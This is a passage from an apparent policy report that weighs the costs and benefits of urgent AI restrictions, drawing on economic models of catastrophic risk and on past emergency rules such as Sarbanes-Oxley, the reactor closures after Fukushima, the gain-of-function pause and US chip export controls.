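The damage in his model rises much faster. Losing a dollar hurts people more when they have few left, so a disaster that takes nearly everything does far more harm per dollar lost than a smaller one. As disasters get larger, the rising damage eventually outweighs the falling probability. The expected value of one more unit of consumption then becomes infinite, unless the analyst sets a limit on how bad things can get. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

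He set such a limit by placing a value on the survival of civilisation. If people value it at about 1,000 times their current consumption and have a 0.5 percent chance of losing it, they would give up around 83 percent of their consumption to remove that chance. The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,000, which nobody knows how to measure.

Weitzman described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle", but he did not want economists to abandon cost-benefit analysis or governments to spend everything on prevention. He thought the theorem mattered most when people had little evidence about how bad the damage could get. He worried less about asteroids than about climate change because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among a handful of other possible catastrophes, but he thought climate change was more worrying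 than any of them.

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, arguing that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument a year later in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), which argues that a fat tail isn't enough to produce the theorem's result. Either the tail must be very fat or people must be extremely averse to risk, and they must also regard losing all consumption as infinitely bad. On that last assumption, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it would hit, but real societies accept very small risks of disaster when removing them is ruinously expensive.

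Nordhaus also looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe collapses were common, but the largest were too rare for the dismal theorem to apply unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally find. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real case where the theorem applied, but he recommended watching for one. His examples of exotic dangers included "robotic enslavement".

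Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the first reply. He cared more about the basic idea than about his equations. He pointed out that standard climate models take a formula for the damage from a few degrees of warming and extend it to extreme temperatures that nobody has studied. Other formulas fit the evidence on mild warming equally well and lead to much stricter policy recommendations.

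Nordhaus is right that nobody should treat a risk as infinitely bad, but putting a limit on the harm doesn't remove Weitzman's problem, because two analysts who choose different limits can still recommend different policies, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The same is true of AI, where people have even less experience of extreme outcomes. Nordhaus's data on past collapses are little help, because none of those collapses involved a technology like AI.

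His most useful point for an urgent AI rule is that the choice of policy should depend on the harm it can prevent. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, he argued, their size shouldn't affect which measure a government chooses. Similarly, suspending one model for a month might prevent many computer break-ins but do almost nothing about a future AI system that escapes human control.

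An analyst should therefore give each danger its own f, the share of the harm that the restriction would prevent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a $50 billion cyberattack, and the suspension would prevent a fifth of the harm. The expected benefit is $500 million. Suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the suspension would prevent one ten-thousandth of the harm. That adds only $1 million. If the analyst used one-fifth for both dangers, the catastrophe would appear to add $2 billion and would dominate the decision.

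### Precaution and pricing

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, has argued against both ignoring worst cases and obsessing over them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he wrote that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance because inaction can cause serious harm too. A regulator who followed it consistently could neither suspend an AI model that hospitals use nor leave it running. Sunstein thought that in practice people apply the principle only to the danger that frightens them. He also described "probability neglect", in which people with a vivid disaster in mind react almost as strongly to a tiny chance of it as to a large one.

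Sunstein still thought regulators could reasonably act to rule out the worst case when they face a possible catastrophe and can't judge its probability, provided that doing so doesn't cost too much or create a comparable danger. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he added that it can be worth giving something up to avoid an irreversible loss while people learn more. That argument supports a short suspension better than a permanent ban. But he noted that precautions can also have irreversible effects. Some AI restrictions may have them, for instance if allied governments lose trust in American models.

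The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected to pricing such harms at all. In *Priceless* (2004), they argued that a dollar figure for a human life has no real meaning, and that discounting future deaths makes even enormous long-term harms look small. They also thought cost-benefit analysis favours industry in practice, because compliance costs are easy to count while agencies often leave out benefits they can't price. They wanted governments to decide such questions through open debate about fairness and precaution.

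Their objection applies to the break-even formula when the harm is deaths. Suppose a $500 million suspension would prevent a fifth of the deaths from an attack that would otherwise kill 1,000 people. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, f × H is $2 billion, and the suspension breaks even at a 25 percent chance of attack. If the real chance is 1 percent, the suspension prevents two expected deaths, at $250 million each. An official can tell a minister about the two deaths and the $500 million without pricing anyone's life. But the minister's decision will still imply whether preventing a death is worth more than $250 million.

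Pricing lives can also justify more protection. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often argue for such spending by counting all possible future people. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base their policies on that argument, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. Ackerman and Heinzerling are more convincing about harms that analysts leave out of their calculations. In an AI emergency, those omissions can favour either side, since nobody has put a price on the attack that a restriction might prevent or the diagnosis that a doctor might miss because of it.

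### How much AI risk is worth accepting?

Several economists have modelled the dangers of AI directly. Charles Jones of Stanford asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest example, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the gains.

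How much risk is acceptable depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Under a common assumption (logarithmic utility), society should use the AI for 40 years and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent, because rich people would gain little from more income and still lose a lot by dying. Jones found that people should accept far more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

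Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to let society pause the AI while researchers make it safer, and to allow some growth without it. Both changes weakened the case for accepting high risks. Jones's original model offered a choice between using the AI and giving it up, which resembles the choice between leaving an AI model running and withdrawing it forever. As in the suspension example, adding a pause can change which choice is best.

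In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) began with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its national income to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5 percent of national income a year. In the book version of the paper, spending at least 1 percent a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most of the cases he modelled, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

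These figures depend heavily on how much risk the spending removes. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a newsletter for investors, reports that the best level of spending in Jones's model is 5.9 percent of national income if the measures remove a fifth of the risk instead of half. It reaches 29.5 percent if the model counts future generations.

Jones's value of life makes almost any urgent restriction look cheap. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a suspension that cost $0.5 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone in the country dying by one in seven million. But nobody can measure so small a change, or even tell whether the suspension would reduce the risk or raise it by the same amount, for example by making AI companies less open with the government. An official who cites extinction as a reason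 for an urgent rule should be able to explain how the rule would make extinction less likely.

### Learning before or after adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied less extreme harms. In their model, a new technology makes each sector of the economy more productive but may turn out harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. Society should adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as people become more confident that it is safe.

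Acemoglu and Lensman also found that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. If a technology's possible damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity, a more powerful version does more harm when something goes wrong. Companies adopt it too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they cause. A single rule for the whole economy helps but usually can't fix this, because some uses are more dangerous than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors, and calls the case for slower deployment tentative.

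Gans (2024) argued that if people learn about a technology's harms mostly by using it rather than by waiting, delaying adoption also delays the discovery of problems. In his view, this can favour faster adoption, especially if users can stop using the technology once a problem appears. He also cited evidence that the mere threat of regulation can discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it began to seem likely that more companies would be held liable for faulty products.

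Both arguments can hold for different questions about the same model. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a bypass works and what abilities it unlocks, so a suspension need not slow them down. But laboratory tests can't measure how many people would try to misuse the model. The developer might learn that from users' activity, but only while the model is available to users. A suspension is therefore most useful when laboratory tests could settle the question.

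### When should superintelligence arrive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive will die without it and it might cure ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it goes well. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

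Most of his paper is about how long to wait. Each year of delay lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. He uses a basic model to calculate the best wait when launching now carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. If safety work cuts that risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about nine years. If it halves the risk each year, the best wait is four years. If it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

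Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it. He therefore favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. If researchers can also test the system, a fixed launch date is worse than launching when tests go well and waiting when they go badly. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, which is also true of a suspension.

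He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Officials might impose it too early, find nothing, and lose the public's support for a later pause that matters more. Developers in less careful countries might continue the work, or a temporary pause might become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

The statistician Olle Häggström objected in *Full speed ahead*, calling the position that AI development should speed up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Part of the dispute is about whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. In earlier work, he found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if it made extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that considering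 only existing people is the correct view.

The 97 percent figure also depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and the best waits in his models are somewhat longer when he allows for this reluctance. The comparison with surgery has another weakness, because a patient chooses to have an operation, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, including people who would rather keep their 40 years.

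Simpler models make the same trade-off easier to see. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares the danger of launching an advanced AI with the other dangers people face while they wait. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk people face from other dangers that year. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, but he called any such estimate very speculative. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, likewise concludes that delay tends to make humanity safer if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks to humanity's survival, and less safe otherwise.

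An official cannot use any of these models to decide whether to suspend an existing chatbot for three weeks. The models cover delays to a whole technology, often lasting years, whereas a company whose chatbot is suspended can keep developing its next AI model. But their results suggest that a restriction is worth more when people use the time to make a system safer or to learn about it.

### What can an official estimate in 48 hours?

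The direct cost of a restriction is the easiest part of the comparison to estimate. A developer can report within hours how many people and companies use a model and what they pay. Officials can call a few hospitals, banks and security teams to ask what they would do without it. The developer can also estimate how long it would take to fix the flaw, though it has an interest in making the fix sound easy.

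Testers can learn a good deal about f in the same time by checking whether the reported bypass works and trying the same task on rival models, as Anthropic did with eight of them in June 2026. If several models that anyone can download do the task equally well, f is small. Testers should also try to extend the bypass to more dangerous tasks, which Anthropic's comparison left out.

Officials must give the probability and size of an unprecedented attack as ranges, along with slow effects such as lost trust. Suppose they put the cost of a suspension at $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion, the harm from an attack at $10 billion to $100 billion, and f at 0.05 to 0.3. The break-even probability then ranges from 1 percent to 160 percent, and at the top of that range the suspension couldn't be worthwhile even if an attack were certain. This range is too wide to be useful, but officials can see which figures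 they need to narrow.

If rival models fail the test, f might be at least 0.2, which lowers the top of the range to 40 percent. If banks and power companies then explain why a successful attack would cost at least $40 billion, the top falls to 10 percent. Officials can then compare a break-even probability of between 1 and 10 percent with experts' estimates of the chance of an attack. The suspension is worthwhile if those estimates run from 15 to 30 percent, but not if they run from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. If they run from 2 to 20 percent, the comparison is inconclusive, and the best choice is probably whichever measure is easy to reverse and lets investigators learn most.

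Experts should each estimate the risk as a number before they hear one another's estimates. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed on the wording.

Officials should also repeat the calculation without the most extreme scenario. If a suspension is worthwhile only when they include a small chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, the minister should know that before signing the order.

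## What did later reviews of emergency rules in other fields find?

Researchers can check a hurried estimate once a rule has been in force for a few years. They have done so for an American accounting law, whose first cost estimate was far too low, and for the closure of nuclear reactors in Germany and Japan. The German debate had largely ignored deaths from air pollution. The US government also commissioned a study of risky virus research while funding for that research was paused, but nobody appears to have estimated what the pause cost.

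### An accounting law passed after Enron and WorldCom

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted it had wrongly accounted for $3.8 billion of expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later, with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate.

Section 404 became the law's most disputed part. Hodgson Russ' *SEC Approves One-Year Extension for Small Public Companies* (2008) sets out its two requirements. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess each year whether their company's internal controls work, and Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Internal controls are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a payment.

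The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rules. After companies protested that its first estimate of the work was far too low, the SEC (2003) recalculated and put the cost at $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company. The per-company figure covered about $56,000 of staff time and $35,000 for outside professionals, but not the extra fees auditors would charge for their attestations. The SEC warned that many companies would pay more than the average in the first year.

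Companies soon expected to pay far more. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance chiefs, found in May 2003 that the average company it surveyed expected about 6,000 hours of work, according to *The costs of compliance*. In a later FEI survey, which Euromoney's *Compliance with SOX Section 404 could cost big companies $4.6 million* summarised, companies expected 15,000 hours at a cost of just under $2 million, plus $590,000 in audit fees. In March 2005, 217 companies reported their actual first-year costs to FEI, which averaged $4.36 million.

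That is 48 times the SEC's figure, but the comparison is unfair because the companies in the 2005 survey had average revenues of $5 billion, while the SEC's average covered more than 13,000 companies, most of them much smaller. The SEC also left out the attestation fees. Its estimate was still far too low. The consultancy Charles River Associates, working for the largest audit firms, put the first-year cost at over $1 million even for companies with a market value between $75 million and $700 million.

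Regulators made the first large correction in 2007, less than three years after big companies began to comply. A new standard for auditors and new guidance for managers let both groups concentrate on the controls most likely to prevent a serious misstatement (Faegre Drinker, 2009). The SEC also began studying the costs. The Accountant reported that the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, wanted to be sure that section 404 did not "impose unnecessary or disproportionate burdens on smaller companies".

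For that study, the SEC's economists (2009) surveyed companies about their compliance costs before and after the 2007 changes. Among companies subject to both parts of section 404, the average cost fell 19 percent, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million a year. Most executives also said that the law had improved their internal controls. Neither result shows whether section 404 was worthwhile. Executives know what they spend on compliance, but they can only guess how many frauds it prevents, and most of the benefit of preventing fraud goes to investors.

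Smaller companies were worse off because part of an audit's cost is the same whatever a company's size, a concern the Financial Executives blog (2009) noted. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's attestation for them, including by a year in June 2008 and, according to GAO, by another six months in October 2009. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million waited eight years to learn whether the requirement would apply to them, until Congress permanently exempted them in July 2010.

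The postponements also created a comparison group. The economist Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above the $75 million line, which had to comply with section 404 from 2004, with companies just below it, which did not. The companies above the line paid higher audit fees and reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests that the law improved some accounts. But compliance lowered their market value on balance. Iliev's result is better evidence than the surveys because it doesn't depend on executives' opinions, though it covers only companies near the line.

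### Was the law a mistake?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that Congress had passed the law in a panic. In her view, it ignored research suggesting that several of the law's requirements would not help investors. Most of that research concerned requirements outside section 404, such as the rule that only independent directors may sit on a company's audit committee. Romano wanted Congress to make these requirements optional. She later argued that laws passed in a financial crisis should expire unless Congress renews them.

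John Coates of Harvard defended the law in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007). He expected its costs to fall after the first years and its benefits, such as fewer frauds and cheaper capital for honest companies, to arrive slowly and be hard to measure. In 2014 he and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the law's effects. They concluded that costs had fallen and financial reporting had probably improved, but that researchers still could not say whether the law had done more good than harm. The law had applied to nearly every listed company at once, which left few unaffected companies for comparison.

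More research may not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Romano would let a hurried law lapse unless its supporters can justify it, while Coates would keep it and let regulators repair it. The history of section 404 gives each of them some support. The official cost estimate was as poor as Romano would expect of a hurried law, but regulators and Congress later reduced the burden without repealing the law.

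### Germany's reactors

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Within days, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months, although it had extended the lives of all German reactors the previous autumn. During those months, an official safety commission examined the plants and found them better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. Parliament nevertheless made the closures permanent that summer and set closing dates for the other reactors, the last of which shut in April 2023.

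*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimated what the reactor closures cost. *Out of phase* (Deschênes, 2022) explains the method. The three economists trained a model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then ran the model with and without the closed reactors. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures.

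Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 working paper gave a higher figure, $12 billion, that people still quote. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported that the pollution accounted for $8.7 billion of that. If all of the $8.7 billion reflects the 1,100 deaths, that works out to about $7.9 million per life, and a lower value per life would reduce the total.

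The break-even formula shows roughly how dangerous the reactors would have to be to justify this cost. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, or a little under €200 billion. At €200 billion per accident, the closures would break even if they removed a 1.5 to 4 percent chance of an accident each year. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents of this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten or so German reactors that closed by 2019 would have had a 0.14 percent chance of such an accident each year. An accident would therefore have to cost at least €2 trillion for the closures to be worthwhile. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to think the benefits exceeded the costs.

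These calculations leave out the relief of people who were afraid of living near a reactor. They also depend on what would have happened to the reactors without the emergency decision. A 2002 law had already limited their lifetimes, and the opposition parties objected to the 2010 extension. If a later government had reversed that extension, several reactors would have closed during the 2010s anyway, and the emergency decision would account for less of the cost. Mark Delucchi, an outside researcher interviewed for Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, thought it more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term.

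Estimates of the deaths vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, attributes 5,800 deaths to the closures. WePlanet, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, gives 19,200, but it assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output. Jarvis and colleagues' method is more reliable because it estimates rather than assumes which plants replaced the lost output.

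None of this research changed the policy. The government kept the last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months in the winter of 2022 to 2023 because of a gas shortage, not air pollution. Jarvis told Grist that the debate had focused on electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best".

### Electricity prices and deaths in Japan

After the accident, operators shut Japan's reactors one by one for routine inspections, and the government and local authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 none was running, though Japan had never ordered them all to close at once. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015.

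*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) looked for deaths caused by higher electricity prices. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and asked the government for permission to raise prices. Prices rose most in regions that had relied on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region and by 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear plants. Households responded by using less electricity, especially in winter.

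Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling. Neidell and colleagues compared monthly deaths in 21 large cities and tested whether very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 to the higher prices. Scaling up from these cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population, they estimated more than 4,500 deaths nationwide.

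The national figure is less certain than the figure for the cities, because it assumes that people in small towns responded to prices and cold in the same way. The data on household electricity spending also leave out people who live alone, so the study can't show how much they cut their electricity use. Some of the increase in electricity prices came from more expensive oil rather than from the closures. Neidell and colleagues accounted for nationwide changes by comparing regions, but regions that burned more oil after the closures were also more exposed to the rise in oil prices.

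The study compares the 4,500 deaths with a projection that radiation from the accident would eventually kill about 130 people. This comparison doesn't show that closing the other reactors was a mistake, because closing them could only prevent future accidents, and the 130 deaths come from one that had already happened. The projection also excludes the more than 2,000 deaths that officials in Fukushima prefecture have linked to the evacuation and its aftermath. Neidell and colleagues did not estimate the chance of another accident before operators had improved their defences, which a proper comparison would need.

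The government could also have prevented some of these deaths without restarting a reactor, for example by helping elderly people pay for heating. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that in some places, government campaigns to save electricity during the shortage increased deaths on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

### A pause on risky virus research

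In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, often to learn how it might evolve. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency also disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu virus. In October, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped 21 projects it was funding and later let at least ten resume.

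The government published no estimate of what the pause would cost, but it commissioned a study of the research's risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, won the $1.1 million contract in March 2015. The firm produced a draft that December. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, the biosecurity specialist Lynn Klotz (2015) noted that the public had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, so he examined only one chapter.

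Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented its design in January 2016. Casagrande (2016) explains in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that his team calculated the risk from accidents by multiplying the chance that an infection gets out of the laboratory, the chance that the resulting outbreak escapes local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do. They then compared altered viruses with natural ones and found that a flu strain that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected would be more dangerous than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits they considered was less dangerous than the 1918 pandemic flu.

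They could put fewer numbers on deliberate misuse, but they calculated that if someone stole a virus and secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, thefts would add as much risk as accidents. They could only describe the benefits, using published research and interviews. For example, they judged some gain-of-function work on coronaviruses essential for developing laboratory animals that get sick the way people do, while some other work had alternatives.

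NIH had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident, which the team could not supply. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that the United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents. They found only one source that measured human error directly in biological laboratories, so they borrowed error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. They could say that a laboratory infection was about 3 percent as likely with SARS as with seasonal flu, which laboratories handle under looser precautions, but they could not convert this into an absolute risk because the risk for seasonal flu was unknown.

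Without that number, nobody could calculate a break-even probability, and scientists' estimates were too far apart to help. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a laboratory working with a dangerous, transmissible flu virus had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who ran such a laboratory, replied that an infection would spread outside his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

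### What replaced the pause

The government's biosecurity advisers used Gryphon's results in their recommendations (NSABB 2016, draft report). In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review of individual projects. Officials could fund an experiment likely to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous only if they judged that its benefits justified its risks and that no safer method would work. They reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years, and critics complained that the criteria were vague.

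The advisers had also recommended a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses. According to Ritterson and Casagrande, the White House guidance of January 2017 did not address this recommendation. So the government changed its policy without starting to collect the data its own assessment had lacked.

The COVID-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, revived the argument. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing the new policy. The order contains no estimate of the suspension's costs, so the second pause began with no more prior assessment than the first.

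### Missed costs, delays and data

| Rule | Cost missed or underestimated | Time until the main study | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 | Staff time and audit fees | 7 years | Lighter audits in 2007, exemption for small companies in 2010 |
| German reactor closures | Deaths from coal pollution | 11 years | No reversal |
| Japanese reactor closures | Deaths in cold weather | 10 years | Lasting restarts from 2015, before the study |
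| Gain-of-function pause | Delayed research, still unmeasured | 14 months | Review of individual projects from December 2017 |

Officials missed the reactor closures' largest harms to health partly because, as Wiener would have predicted, those harms fell outside nuclear safety. A commission that examines reactors has no reason to count deaths from coal smoke or cold homes.

The gain-of-function study came soonest because the government ordered it when it announced the pause. The study had money and a deadline but lacked accident records. The reactor studies had data, because power plants' output, electricity prices and deaths were already being recorded for reasons unrelated to the closures. But neither government had committed to a review, and the results arrived too late to affect the main decisions. Reviews of Section 404 had some data and some official support, since companies published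 their audit fees and the SEC could survey them. Section 404 is the only one of these rules that officials corrected while measuring its costs.

### Has a review ever vindicated an emergency rule?

These cases can't show how emergency rules fare in general, because they include only rules that someone chose to study. Economists are more likely to study a rule if they suspect it had a surprising side effect, and a rule that worked without surprises may never be studied. Laws that legislators must revisit before an expiry date are a different sample, which has its own problems.

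In 2011, after a review, the SEC's staff recommended keeping one part of section 404, the auditor's attestation, for companies worth between $75 million and $250 million. The staff found that its costs had declined and that accounts were more reliable when an auditor was involved, according to a statement by the Center for Audit Quality that Going Concern published. The centre represents audit firms, which earn fees from the requirement.

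Reinforced cockpit doors are a clearer success. US aviation officials ordered airlines to install them in January 2002, after the September 11 attacks, without taking public comments first. Mark Stewart and John Mueller (2008) estimated that each year the doors cost $40 million and saved about 50 lives, or $800,000 per life saved. They estimated that armed air marshals, a program the government expanded after the attacks, cost $180 million per life saved.

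Both estimates assume that attacks would otherwise have killed about 300 people a year, which nobody can verify. But the doors would be worth their cost even if the danger were a tenth as large, since each life saved would then cost $8 million, below the usual threshold of $10 million. The air marshals cost far more than that threshold per life saved, even under the original assumption.

The doors also created a new risk. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Stewart and Mueller's 2008 analysis came before the crash, so it could not have counted those deaths.

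## How have urgent AI rules been revised or withdrawn?

Governments and AI companies changed or dropped many of their urgent AI rules between 2022 and 2026. They usually gave a reason but seldom published evidence of what the old rule had cost or prevented. American officials tightened the chip controls when exporters found gaps in them, and loosened them after lobbying, trade talks and an election.

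### Closing gaps in the chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on AI chips as an interim final rule on 7 October 2022. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes the aim as keeping advanced processors from China's military and surveillance agencies. The bureau phased the rule in, applying limits on chip-making equipment at once and limits on Americans working for certain Chinese chip factories five days later. To reduce disruption to supply chains, it also issued a temporary licence that let some manufacturing in China continue if the products were for use elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

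The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon began selling China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing power but a slower connection of 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023, about a year after the first rule, the bureau closed this gap by dropping the connection test and limiting a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size.

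Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, with some official encouragement. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China if they held back the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept adding controls. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended them to the fast memory that AI chips need. A month later, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check their customers more closely.

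These revisions responded to evidence that companies were getting around the rules. Such evidence doesn't show whether the rules were slowing China's AI developers or whether the gain was worth the lost sales. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*, Senators Maggie Hassan and Mitt Romney asked GAO to study whether the 2022 rule worked and how it affected American companies. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, however, dealt mostly with implementation.

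### Eighteen months without enforcement

The AI diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump became president. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the change would keep the United States ahead in AI.

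An agency needs a new regulation to remove an old one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that a year after the department's press release about rescinding the rule, the department had not taken the necessary steps. Many people had taken the press release to mean that the rule was already gone. The release existed in two versions. In one the department had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it had "initiated" one.

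Exporters had to decide whether to trust a press release over a published regulation. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes one speaker calling this "a really scary place to be". The government has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could penalise a company in 2030 for a sale it made in 2025. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) thought companies could argue that they had relied on the department's announcement, but advised them to check their transactions against the rule.

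GAO also examined whether the department could suspend the rule this way. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to reject it. The department argued that it had only told its own staff how to use their time. GAO disagreed because the announcement lifted licensing and reporting duties for every exporter. It concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. GAO can't compel agencies to comply with its decisions, but under its reasoning an agency must notify Congress when it suspends a rule this way, as it must when it adopts one.

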